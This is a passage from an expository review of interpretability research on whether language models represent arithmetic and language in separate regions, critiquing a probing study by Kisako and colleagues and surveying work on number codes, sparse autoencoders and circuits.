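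All sets of equations had values above 1 from the first layer on, in all three models. In the early layers, however, English spelled-out equations were fairly close to English plain texts, and number questions were closer to the plain texts than fill-in equations and word problems were. Resemblance to ordinary text therefore seems to affect the distances, at least early on. The equations also varied less among themselves than the plain texts did, and this difference in spread can make a GDV negative.

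This ratio uses raw distances, so a few dimensions with large values can dominate it. Any unusual kind of text could also score above 1, so a comparison with legal contracts or recipes would help to show how unusual the equations are.

The sizes of the sets also affect the GDV slightly. If the sets had no internal spread, the GDV would be −1.34 for 500 plain texts and 100 digit equations, but −1.11 for 500 plain texts and 200 spelled-out equations. Two pairs of sets with the same GDV may therefore not be equally well separated.

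### Equal distances and the idea of two regions

If the model had one region for language and one for arithmetic, sets from the same region should lie close together and sets from different regions far apart. Kisako and colleagues report that pairs of one language set and one arithmetic set are about equally far apart, which fits this picture. But plain texts should also lie closer to number questions than to equations, and digit equations should lie closer to spelled-out equations than to text. Kisako and colleagues don't make that comparison when they discuss the four basic sets.

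If the distances between sets on the same side were just as large, the four sets would be arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges. Four sets can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and if each set were equally spread out, all three divisions would give the same GDV. Language against arithmetic would then be only one of three equally good divisions, and it would be more accurate to speak of four regions. Kisako and colleagues come closer to this view when they find that word problems form another cluster and conclude that the model has many arithmetic regions for different formats.

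Two clusters can lie far apart and still have the same internal arrangement. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) proposes that a language model represents numbers for different tasks in distinct subspaces, which keeps the tasks from interfering, while preserving the relations between the numbers. "Three" would then lie between "two" and "four" in every subspace, however far apart the subspaces were. The GDV averages over all pairs of points, so it can't detect such a shared arrangement.

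### Two-dimensional plots

Kisako and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the hidden states from layers 1, 10 and 20 and the final layer of each model. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two directions shows as much of the variation as any two-dimensional projection can.

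Projecting points onto a plane can shrink the distances between them but never stretch them, so two sets that a line separates in such a plot are also separable in the full space. Overlap is much less informative, because the sets may differ in any of the thousands of directions that the plot leaves out. This explains how 木迫 and colleagues could describe the points as scattered in the early layers, even though the classifier already separates them perfectly there.

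The paper reports that by the middle layers the points had gathered into three clusters: language, calculation and number questions. The main experiment counts number questions as language, but here they form their own cluster, so these plots fit the idea of two regions rather poorly.

Another plot, for Gemma, includes English texts with their words in random order. These lie close to the intact texts, and both are far from the spelled-out equations. The two kinds of text gradually move apart in later layers. Breaking a sentence's grammar therefore moves it much less than replacing it with an equation, which is some evidence that the difference between text and equations is large. But a shuffled sentence keeps all its words and an equation has almost none of them, so vocabulary could account for much of the difference.

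PCA finds the largest differences among hidden states without using the labels, but those differences can be trivial and needn't be the model's own main divisions. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied the differences between the hidden states of paired words at the start of a small Gemma model, and the first principal component mainly reflected a difference in word length. The results also depend on the choice of inputs. If 30% of a dataset is equations, the hidden states will vary a great deal between equations and everything else, however little that difference matters in the model's ordinary use.

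### Clusters without preset labels

The GDV measures only how separate the groups are that a researcher has labelled. Metzner, Schilling and Krauss (2023) showed this in *Beyond Labels* with three artificial clusters. Giving two of them the same label made the data look less clustered, and random labels brought the GDV to zero, although the points themselves had not changed. They proposed a measure that needs no labels, the entropy of a histogram of the distances between all pairs of points. This entropy is low when the distances bunch around a few values, as they do for tight clusters. They suggested applying the measure to language models, but a low entropy would show only that clusters exist, and researchers would still have to find out what the clusters contain.

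Li and colleagues instead looked for groups with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. Their autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b had about 16,000 features, of which 41 were active at a time on average.

They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. For every pair of features they then calculated how strongly the two tended to occur together. Their most successful measure was the phi coefficient, an ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data:

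*φ* = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁) / √(*m*₁• *m*₀• *m*•₁ *m*•₀)

Here *m*₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, *m*₀₀ the number in which neither is, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The terms with dots are totals, such as the total number of blocks in which the first feature is active. A clustering algorithm then grouped the features using only these coefficients, not the features' directions.

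When Li and colleagues set the number of groups to two, one group was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English documents. When they set it to three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer texts such as scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried. They call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

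They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. One test compared the lobes with clusters based only on direction, and the match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. The other used a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how sharply the lobes are divided, because with 16,000 features even a modest link between lobe and direction can be many standard deviations from chance.

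This is better evidence for a large-scale division than a GDV with preset labels, because the researchers chose only the number of groups, not their contents. But the lobe that contains mathematics also contains code, and its documents include much more than arithmetic, so the division isn't between language and arithmetic. Features active in the same 256 tokens may also have little in common except the kind of document they appear in.

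The result also comes from a small 2024 model, and later work has mostly addressed other questions about features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, studies groups of features that vary together continuously and form a single geometric shape, a much finer structure than a lobe. Researchers could easily test for a direct link to the equation study by checking which lobe is most active when Gemma processes "3*1-2=?" and when it processes "three times one minus two equals?". If the equation in words mainly activated the English lobe, the lobes would reflect notation more than calculation.

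## What the controlled stimuli rule out and what they leave open

A perfect boundary and a gap between clusters both show that a model's hidden states for equations differ from those for other text, but not which feature of the input causes the difference. Equations contain digits, concern numbers, call for a numerical answer and follow a rigid format, and any of these could separate them from sentences even in a model that did no arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues chose their inputs to rule out several such explanations, with mixed success.

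### Digits, topic, answers and language

The most obvious difference is that equations consist of digits and symbols, and sentences of letters. The spelled-out equations control for this "more or less", as Kisako and colleagues write, which seems about right. The classifier grouped "three times one minus two equals?" with "3*1-2=?", so it can't have been detecting digits alone. But it was trained on both formats, and a linear classifier adds up contributions from many directions. It could give weight to one direction that reflects digits and another that reflects number words, and so classify both formats as arithmetic even if they had nothing else in common.

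The number questions control for numerical topic, and they fall on the language side even though they are about numbers. However, the paper's example, "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?", contains no numerals, while every equation contains several. If the other number questions also lack numerals, numerical topic can't explain the separation, but the presence of numerals still could. Questions that contain numerals but need no calculation would have been a stricter control.

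The type of answer matters because the last token's hidden state also reflects what the model is about to write. After an equation the model should write a number, but after a web text it could write almost anything. Kisako and colleagues addressed this by choosing questions with numerical answers and telling the model to answer only with numbers. This works fairly well for comparing number questions with equations. The answers may still differ in size, because those to the equations run from 1 to 10 and the paper gives no range for the number questions. If many of the latter were years or large quantities, the classifier could pick up the size of the expected answer.

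The language an input is written in is a less serious confound. English and Chinese appear in both the arithmetic and the language inputs, so recognising either one doesn't help to separate them. Japanese, Russian and Arabic appear only in the plain texts, which makes 300 of the 700 language inputs easier to classify but can't explain the score on the rest.

Kisako and colleagues gave the equations and number questions an instruction but entered the plain texts without one. A classifier that detected only the instruction could therefore label the plain texts as language and everything else as arithmetic. It would be 80% accurate, classifying all 500 plain texts and 300 equations correctly and only the 200 number questions incorrectly. Those questions are thus the only language inputs that test whether the classifier can tell language from arithmetic without relying on the instruction. The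 instruction could also account for some unknown part of each distance between plain texts and equations. Using the same neutral instruction for all sets, or none, would fix both problems.

### The final token and the embedding layer

If sentences ended in full stops and equations in question marks, a classifier trained on the last token's hidden state could succeed by telling the two marks apart. Kisako and colleagues therefore ended most of their inputs with "?". They also make the stronger claim that a difference in tokens alone can't explain the separation, because the classifier failed at the embedding layer and succeeded at the next layer.

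The conclusion holds only for the last token. All inputs that end in "?" have the same vector for that token at the embedding layer, however different their vocabularies, but one attention step later that vector can mix in information from all the earlier words.

A small invented example shows how this happens. Take the inputs "two plus two?" and "who are you?", and suppose that the embedding layer gives each token a vector of only two numbers:

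| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| two | (4, 0) |
| plus | (3, 1) |
| who | (0, 4) |
| are | (1, 3) |
| you | (0, 3) |
| ? | (2, 2) |

Both inputs end at the same point, (2, 2), so no boundary can separate them. Now let one attention head at the question mark give each of the four tokens a weight of ¼, and suppose its learned matrix leaves the vectors unchanged. Its output is the average of the four vectors:

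- "two plus two?" gives ¼ × [(4, 0) + (3, 1) + (4, 0) + (2, 2)] = (3.25, 0.75)
- "who are you?" gives ¼ × [(0, 4) + (1, 3) + (0, 3) + (2, 2)] = (0.75, 3)

The layer adds this output to the vector that was already there. The question mark's vector is now (5.25, 2.75) in the first input and (2.75, 5) in the second. The line where the two coordinates are equal separates these two points.

This step doesn't compute two plus two. "Plus two two?" would end up at the same point, because an average ignores order. The separation comes entirely from the earlier words, yet it has the pattern Kisako and colleagues found, with failure at the embedding layer and success immediately after it. A real layer has many heads with unequal weights, information about word order, and a feed-forward block, but these don't weaken the argument because they give the model more ways to bring earlier words into the last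 position.

A fairer test at the embedding layer would average the vectors of all tokens in an input and train the classifier on the averages. If this classifier separated equations from sentences perfectly, the result at layer 1 would need no further explanation. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which studies how models represent ten emotions, includes a comparable baseline. A probe on the token embeddings scored 54.5%, almost the same as a classifier that used only the words of the text (54.6%).

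Other work also suggests that early layers closely reflect vocabulary. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could identify the token at a given position most easily from the earliest layers. This evidence is indirect because the equation study depends on what the last position picks up from other tokens, not on how easily its own token can be identified.

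*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the three models in the equation study. The researchers trained probes on the last token of a request to predict, among other things, whether answering it requires processing, such as arithmetic, counting or comparison, or only looking something up. At layer 1, this probe was already right for 92.5% of 160 validation requests, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy peaked at 99.4% at layer 7 of 32.

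That peak is early. In Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment on a closely related model, the last token of a sum didn't need information from the other numbers until about halfway through the layers. If the same holds for these requests, the probe detects that a request calls for processing well before the model does any. The boundary at layer 1 in the equation study probably also reflects recognition of the input, most likely from its vocabulary.

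### Number questions against spelled-out equations

The least confounded comparison in the study is between number questions and spelled-out equations. Both sets follow the same instruction, consist of words, are split equally between English and Chinese, and call for a numerical answer. The main classifier made no mistakes on held-out data, so it separated these two sets as well.

The two English sets still differ, mostly in vocabulary and form. The English equations use only number words and four other words, while the number questions can use any words and vary from one to the next. The equations in the paper's examples also follow one template, in which three numbers alternate with two operators and "equals?" comes last. An attention head that mainly attends to the previous token would copy "equals" into the position of the question mark, and a classifier could separate the two sets from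 that alone. It could also use length, because equations built from one template have nearly the same number of tokens.

The 2025 study also gives no accuracy for either digit or spelled-out equations, so it is unclear how often the models solved the spelled-out ones. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that models solve problems in digits almost perfectly but do substantially worse when the same problems are in words. In the 2026 follow-up by Kisako and colleagues, which used different prompts from the 2025 study, Llama-3.1-8B answered 96.0% of digit expressions correctly and 85.2% of spelled-out ones. The classifier's training data count a hidden state as arithmetic even if the model gets the equation wrong. Repeating the analysis with only correctly solved equations would at least tie the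 arithmetic class to successful calculation.

### Comparing hidden states with word counts

The simplest way to test whether vocabulary explains a probe's success is to train a second classifier on word counts instead of the model's hidden states. Researchers count the words in each text, usually weighting the counts with TF-IDF to reduce the influence of words found in many texts. They then train a linear classifier on these counts, using the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model adds anything to the word counts.

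Kisako and colleagues report no such baseline. A rule that checks only for "=", "equals" or its Chinese counterpart would probably be enough for their equations.

Several recent probing studies include the comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) covers the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. Choo and colleagues' requests have three yes-or-no labels for whether the request needs outside information, needs processing, and asks for an action such as a booking. The table gives their results for Llama along with those for the ten emotions.

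| What the classifier predicts | Chance | Word counts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten emotions | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| One of six levels of cognitive complexity | 16.7% | 73% | about 90% |
| Three labels for a request, all correct | 12.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |

Hidden states did better in all three cases, by 9 to 17 percentage points, but word counts alone were far above chance. How well word counts work depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word patterns detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. They were less successful with sentiment, where "not bad" is praise. Equations are much more like the toxic texts, because a few distinctive words are enough to identify them.

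Hidden states can also do worse than word counts. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On captions in which researchers swapped spatial words, such as "on" for "beneath", a probe on CLIP's hidden states scored far lower than the same probe on word counts. A tie in the equation study would therefore at least show that the hidden states had kept the relevant words.

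### Choosing inputs where vocabulary misleads

When the wording of every input suggests its correct label, no baseline can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the label. Choo and colleagues addressed this with 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One is a request for the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which lists 44 USB-C cables. The title suggests that someone must check live inventory to answer, but the request already contains the number.

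There were 70 misleading requests for the label that concerns processing. The word-count classifier got 44.3% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, as expected when the wording suggests the wrong label. The Llama probe got 67.1%, down from 97.3% on ordinary requests. With only 70 requests, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the probe still did better than chance. The hidden states evidently contained information about the need for processing that the word counts did not. But the 30-point drop suggests that much of the probe's success on ordinary requests depended on cues that usually accompany the right label. Part of the drop could also come from the unfamiliar style of the new requests, which other language models wrote and screened.

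An equation study could use the same approach. Choo and colleagues had a model write their requests, and one of the examples they gave it describes a form with 37 in its "total" field and 5 in its "count" field. One version is a request for the value in the "total" field, and the other is a request for "total" divided by "count". The numbers and most of the words are the same, but only the second version requires arithmetic. A boundary that separated the two versions in many such pairs would be much harder to explain by vocabulary than one that separates equations from web texts.

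Number and operator words also occur in questions that require no calculation, such as "The choir sang three times, minus the two soloists. How many times did it sing?" This question contains "three", "times", "minus" and "two", and its answer is a number, but the reader doesn't have to calculate it. If the trained classifier labelled such questions as arithmetic, it would be responding to the words. Kisako and colleagues did not test it on such questions.

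They also tried the reverse, calculations with few of the usual words. Their classifier labelled word problems and fill-in equations as language. A vocabulary detector would do the same with a story about bolts of fiber. The fill-in equations are more informative because "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?" ends in the same symbols as a digit equation, so the classifier can't rely only on an equals sign just before the question mark. It may depend on the mixture of words in the whole input, as in the example with averages, since most words in a fill-in equation are ordinary ones. It could also be responding to the lack of a complete calculation in digits or number words. The existing sets can't distinguish these explanations.

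Scrambled equations would test whether the classifier relies only on vocabulary. "Times three two minus equals one?" has the same words as a spelled-out equation but no value to calculate. A few scrambles would have to be excluded because they happen to form valid equations. If the classifier still labelled the rest as arithmetic at every layer, vocabulary alone would be enough for its classification. It would be more interesting if scrambled and intact equations clustered together in the early layers and separated around the middle layers, where computation at the last token starts to depend on the other numbers. Kisako and colleagues shuffled the words of plain texts but report no such test for equations.

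Spelled-out equations suit this test better than digit equations. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) note in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the Llama-3 models they used represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. A scramble that put "1" next to "2" would therefore create the token "12" and change the vocabulary the test is meant to hold constant.

### Training on one vocabulary and testing on another

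Researchers can also prevent a classifier from learning the test vocabulary. In the equation study, the same few number and operator words appear in both the training and test data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a stricter design for probes that predict statistics of short word sequences. No sequence appears in both the training and test data, so memorising sequences can't help. In a modest version for equations, researchers could train the classifier on examples with "plus" and "minus" and test it on examples with only "times", though "equals" would remain as a cue.

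In a stronger version of the test, researchers would train a classifier to separate digit equations from English number questions, then test it on Chinese spelled-out equations and Chinese number questions. The training and test equations would have no tokens in common except the instruction and possibly the question mark. If the classifier succeeded, the hidden states for both equation formats would differ from those for questions in a similar way, and recognizing familiar words couldn't explain that. Similar length or a similar template still could, so the questions would also need to match the equations in length. Kisako and colleagues trained on both formats at once, so their result doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one format would work on the other.

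*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports the nearest published test. Probes trained to detect errors in bare arithmetic queries reached about 85% accuracy on arithmetic within written-out reasoning, without retraining, which was nearly as accurate as probes trained on the reasoning itself. This suggests that some numerical information is represented the same way in different contexts. But both settings involve calculation, so the result doesn't show that a boundary between arithmetic and language would transfer. Naganna and colleagues trained probes to predict answers in symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code, but used a separate probe for each format.

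A related method keeps the vocabulary but breaks its usual correlation with the label. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this method to check whether probes for grammatical sentences are detecting probable ones, since models give grammatical sentences a higher probability on average. In one condition, the grammatical training sentences are improbable and the ungrammatical ones are probable, so a probe that relied on probability would do badly on new sentences. For arithmetic, a classifier could be trained on word problems with few number words and on questions with many numbers but no calculation. If it then classified ordinary equations as arithmetic, it would have learned something other than the density of number words, and the case for a region tied to calculation would be considerably stronger.

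## Word problems, and whether different formats share one arithmetic representation

The equations in the main experiment contain almost no ordinary language, but people often give language models arithmetic inside sentences. Kisako and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, applying their trained classifier to the fill-in equations and to word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set at about elementary-school level.

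The hidden states for both sets stayed on the language side of the boundary at every layer, and they formed their own clusters, separate from plain language and from equations. The researchers had expected them to start on the language side, while the model worked out what to calculate, and to cross to the arithmetic side at some later layer.

Kisako and colleagues think a model has many arithmetic regions, and that it handles "1+2=3" and a story about John's three books in different regions.

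Alternatively, the classifier may have learned what a short equation looks like, while the model represents the calculation in directions or at token positions the experiment didn't examine. The linear classifier has no "neither" label, so it has to put a recipe or a line of computer code in one of its two categories. A "language" label is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the input as language.

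The fill-in equations support the same conclusion. Kisako and colleagues report in a footnote that the model got about 55% of them right, which they take as a sign that it understood the task. If that figure covers all 200 items, the model answered about 110 correctly while the hidden states for those items stayed on the language side throughout. A model can apparently solve a problem such as subtracting 1 from the number of fingers in a peace sign without its hidden states entering the "arithmetic region".

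The paper doesn't report accuracy on the word problems. The instruction was to answer with numbers alone, which left the model no room to write out its steps, and these problems often need several. The one about the robe, for example, requires halving 2 and adding the result to 2. Models of this size may well fail many such problems when they have to answer immediately, and hidden states from failed attempts are a poor place to look for arithmetic. When a model does write out its steps, much of the calculation happens at tokens after the question.

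### An example with both separation and sharing

The two readings are easier to compare in an invented model whose hidden states have only three numbers. The first depends on the format of the input: 0 for number questions, 4 for word problems and 10 for digit equations. The other two place the answer *n*, from 0 to 9, on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours:

state = (format, cos(36° × *n*), sin(36° × *n*))

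| Input | Answer | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Number question | 3 | (0, −0.31, 0.95) |
| Word problem | 3 | (4, −0.31, 0.95) |
| Digit equation | 3 | (10, −0.31, 0.95) |
| Digit equation | 8 | (10, 0.31, −0.95) |

A support vector machine trained to separate number questions from digit equations puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 5, and every word problem falls on the language side. The word problems also form their own cluster, because the circle they lie on is 2 across, while the nearest number question is 4 away and the nearest equation is 6 away. An equation with the answer 3 is closer to every other equation than to the word problem with the same answer. With one input per answer in each format, the GDV between word problems and equations is about −0.23.

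The invented model thus reproduces the pattern Kisako and colleagues found, yet a single probe can read the answer in all three formats. The probe measures the angle given by the second and third coordinates and divides it by 36°. For each input with the answer 3, the angle is 108°.

A classifier for format can't detect this shared code. The natural test is to train a number probe on one format and apply it to another. If the probe works, that is good evidence of sharing, but it can fail even when the formats share a code. The first coordinate is always 10 in the equations, so a probe trained only on them can give it any weight and cancel the effect with a constant. For example, the probe might estimate the cosine as the second coordinate plus 0.1 × (first coordinate − 10), which is exactly right for every equation. For the word problem with the answer 3, however, the estimate is −0.31 −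 0.6 = −0.91, so the angle comes out as 134° and the probe's output is 3.7, which rounds to 4.

### Circles in real models

Real models have counterparts to the circle in the example. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that hidden states contain components that rise and fall periodically as a number grows. A component with period 10 depends only on the last digit. Ablations showed that the model needs these components to add. Feed-forward blocks mostly used the slowly varying components to approximate the size of the answer, while attention blocks mostly used the fast ones to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

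Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the representation of numbers as a helix. They approximate the hidden state for a number *n* by combining *n* itself with a cosine and sine pair for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *n* increases, the state moves steadily in one direction while each pair traces a circle. They then replaced a model's hidden state for the first number in a sum with a version rebuilt from the helix. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, helical and circular versions preserved the model's answers better than alternatives such as a polynomial, for most numbers of fitted parameters.

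Circles make addition simple because a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. Hidden states at the last token fit a helix for the sum of the two numbers, but the evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

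Models' mistakes led Levy and Geva (2025) to a related code, which they describe in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For example, if the correct answer is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831. Such errors suggest one wrong digit more than a slightly wrong quantity.

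They trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on 200 numbers left out of training. Averaged over all layers from the third on, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method was far less accurate in other bases, such as 7% and 8% in base 9, and a single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. (Base 5 was a partial exception, at 67% and 72%.)

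Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses this code. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit half a turn around its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close. A comparable edit based on a straight-line code for size gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the success rate was low, so the model probably has other sources of the same information. Levy and Geva suggest either a second representation or information that had already passed to later tokens.

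### Transfer from digits to number words

None of this shows that "22" and "twenty-two" share a representation. Levy and Geva tested that in an appendix by applying probes trained on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at layer 14, where the probes identified 35 of the 51 numbers (68.6%). Guessing would give about 2%. Choosing the best layer after the fact inflates the result somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap. The probes were not trained on number words, so the model must represent at least part of a number's identity in the same directions for both notations. However, the test used isolated words and did not require the model to calculate anything.

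Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps different kinds of input, including languages, code and arithmetic, into a shared space in its intermediate layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. For arithmetic, they took 1,123 sums and products, each written in digits and in English, and paired every digit version with every English version. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair's hidden states, which is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.

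The representations of "5+3" and "five plus three" were very similar. Wu and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because "5" and "five" already have similar vectors in the embedding layer. They are more interested in pairs that have the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". These pairs were also more similar than pairs with different values.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the expressions with the same value also contain similar numbers. The second number in every expression is a single digit, so if two sums have the same total, their first numbers differ by at most 8, as in "45+3" and "forty-four plus four". About half of the same-value pairs are pairs of sums like these. Their hidden states could be similar even if the model has not added the numbers. Comparing them with sums such as "forty-four plus five", which has similar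 numbers but a different total, would help settle this.

The finding is still consistent with the perfect boundary between formats. Wu and colleagues tested whether an expression in digits is closer to its own English translation than to other English expressions. This can be true even if every English expression is far from every expression in digits. In the invented model, for example, the word problem with the answer 3 is the nearest word problem to the equation with the answer 3.

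Their second experiment is better evidence because it changes what the model writes. They stopped the model just after the plus sign in equations such as "4=1+3" and added a vector meant to lower the next number by one. They calculated this vector from English prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word has to be "three", by taking the difference between the states for two neighbouring number words. At the best strengths, this worked in over 90% of 846 sums. The model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added "+1", making the equation "4=1+2+1".

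A difference measured between English words therefore shifted a digit by the right amount. The "+1" is weaker evidence about hidden states, because by then the 2 is part of the text and the model can respond to it like any other input. Wu and colleagues also intervened late, at layer 25 in Llama-3. Their result shows that English words and digits share a code for the number the model is about to write, but not whether the model calculates that number the same way in both formats.

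### Numbers in sentences and in written-out solutions

Most studies of how language models encode numbers use bare numbers or sums. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes on numbers in natural sentences about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, then tested them on numbers the probes had not seen in training. They designed their probe on the assumption that each component of the number code is a sine wave. Across six models, probes of this type were over 90% accurate in most of the layers tested.

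Štefánik and colleagues then compared probes trained on different contexts in Llama 3.2 1B. Those trained on sentences also worked in synthetic mathematical contexts, but those trained on synthetic contexts did not generalise to sentences. They take this as a warning against drawing general conclusions from artificial inputs. Judging by the invented model, transfer may run in only one direction because varied sentences force a probe to ignore the context, while uniform sums let it rely on features that happen to be constant. If so, the successful transfers are evidence for a shared code, and the failures are compatible with one.

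These probes read numbers that already appear in the text. Reading the answer to a sum inside a word problem is harder, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* comes closest to testing this. The researchers had Gemma 2 2B solve GSM8K problems that need only addition and write each step as an equation, then examined the hidden state at the equals sign. Error detectors trained on bare sums reached the 85% accuracy mentioned earlier on 685 such steps, where guessing would have given about 50%.

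A probe could in principle read the two numbers from the hidden state and add them itself. To check for this, the researchers probed layer 5, where they could read 88% to 100% of the digits of the numbers being added but not the sum. Probes could read the sum only in later layers, so they depended on work the model had done in between.

This favours the rival reading of the second experiment. At the equals sign of a written step, the model family that Kisako and colleagues studied appears to encode the result of a sum in much the same way in a word problem as in a bare equation. But by then, the model has already turned the story into an equation. How it encodes the result when it has to answer directly from the story, as in the experiment by Kisako and colleagues, remains untested.

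### Addition without numbers in the question

The question "What month is six months after August?" has no digits or plus sign, and a model could answer it without adding, for instance by moving halfway round a circle of twelve months. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Llama 3.1 8B instead converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

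The model adds at layer 18 by solving several small problems in parallel, one for each circle. For 8 + 6, the remainders after division by 5 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The remainders after division by 10 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14, leaving a remainder of 4. These results identify 14 when combined with the remainder after division by 2, which is 0, and a coarser circle with period 100.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's summary, covers hours, days and months. It identifies 28 neurons that write to circles with particular periods. Individual neurons respond in very similar patterns whether the model is working out 7 + 9 or the day two days after Friday. When the researchers shifted the sum along all the circles at once, the month in the model's answer changed accordingly.

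In that last experiment, the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than they naturally are to change the answer, as Goodfire acknowledges in a note. This suggests that the circles are only part of what determines the month. The study also covers a single model and doesn't include questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before July.

It is still the best evidence of sharing, because it identifies the neurons that perform the addition. Kisako and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. If their classifier treated questions about months as it treated word problems, it would label them as language at every layer, even though the model answers them with neurons it also uses for sums in digits. Their conclusion that each format has its own arithmetic region would then apply only to the position of the clusters, not to the calculation.

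### What can be decoded at each depth

The format of an input can be read from a model's hidden states at every layer, but the stages of a calculation can be read only at some layers. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) studied the last token's hidden states across the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed sums such as "66+75". Yan used linear probes to test for the form of the sum, carries and the result. To find where the model's answer stops changing, Yan also applied the model's final matrix, which scores possible next tokens, to the state at each earlier layer.

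| What can be decoded | Where |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum: larger number first, smaller number first, or a number plus itself | Peaks near layer 10 for two-digit numbers, near layer 14 for four-digit ones |
| Whether a column produces a carry | Rises from about layer 14, nearly perfect by layer 19 |
| Which group of ten the total belongs to, such as 500–509 | Rises sharply from layer 16 to layer 19 |
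| Each digit of the total | Highest after about layer 28 |
| Correct next token ranked first | First occurs between layers 23 and 32, most often at 29 |

Yan interprets this as four stages: structure, calculation, an abstract representation of the result, and output. The first two come in a clear order, but the last two overlap. For about 46% of 1,000 sums, the correct token already ranked first by layer 27, before the probes for individual digits plateaued. Yan ran no interventions to test whether the model uses this information.

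In the equation study, a probe trained to read the hundreds digit of the answer in additions peaked at about 90% accuracy on subtractions and 80% on multiplications, where guessing would give 10%. So when problems are written in digits, the three operations seem to share much of their representation of results.

Sharing between formats also seems most likely in the middle layers. Levy and Geva's digit probes worked best on number words at layer 14, and the addition in Goodfire's study happens at layer 18. Both studies used 32-layer models from the Llama 3 family. Wu and colleagues found that the extra similarity between an expression and its translation fell to almost nothing in the later layers, perhaps because the model was by then preparing different outputs.

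The classifier in the equation study scores perfectly at both layer 1 and layer 19, so it can't detect any of these changes. Yan's probes could, but Yan used them only on sums written in digits. Applying the carry probes to "sixty-six plus seventy-five", and then to a one-sentence story with the same two numbers, would show whether the model carries the 1 in the same way across formats.

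## Comparing the circuits that do arithmetic and grammar

Hidden states don't show which parts of a model perform a computation. In their 2026 study, Kisako and colleagues traced the connections that matter for sums and for grammar, and concluded that the two sets are largely separate. Their results for equations written in digits and in words also differ greatly from those they got with a classifier a year earlier.

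### How to find a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each node adds its output to a running total that every later node takes as input, so an edge connects each node to every node after it. Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

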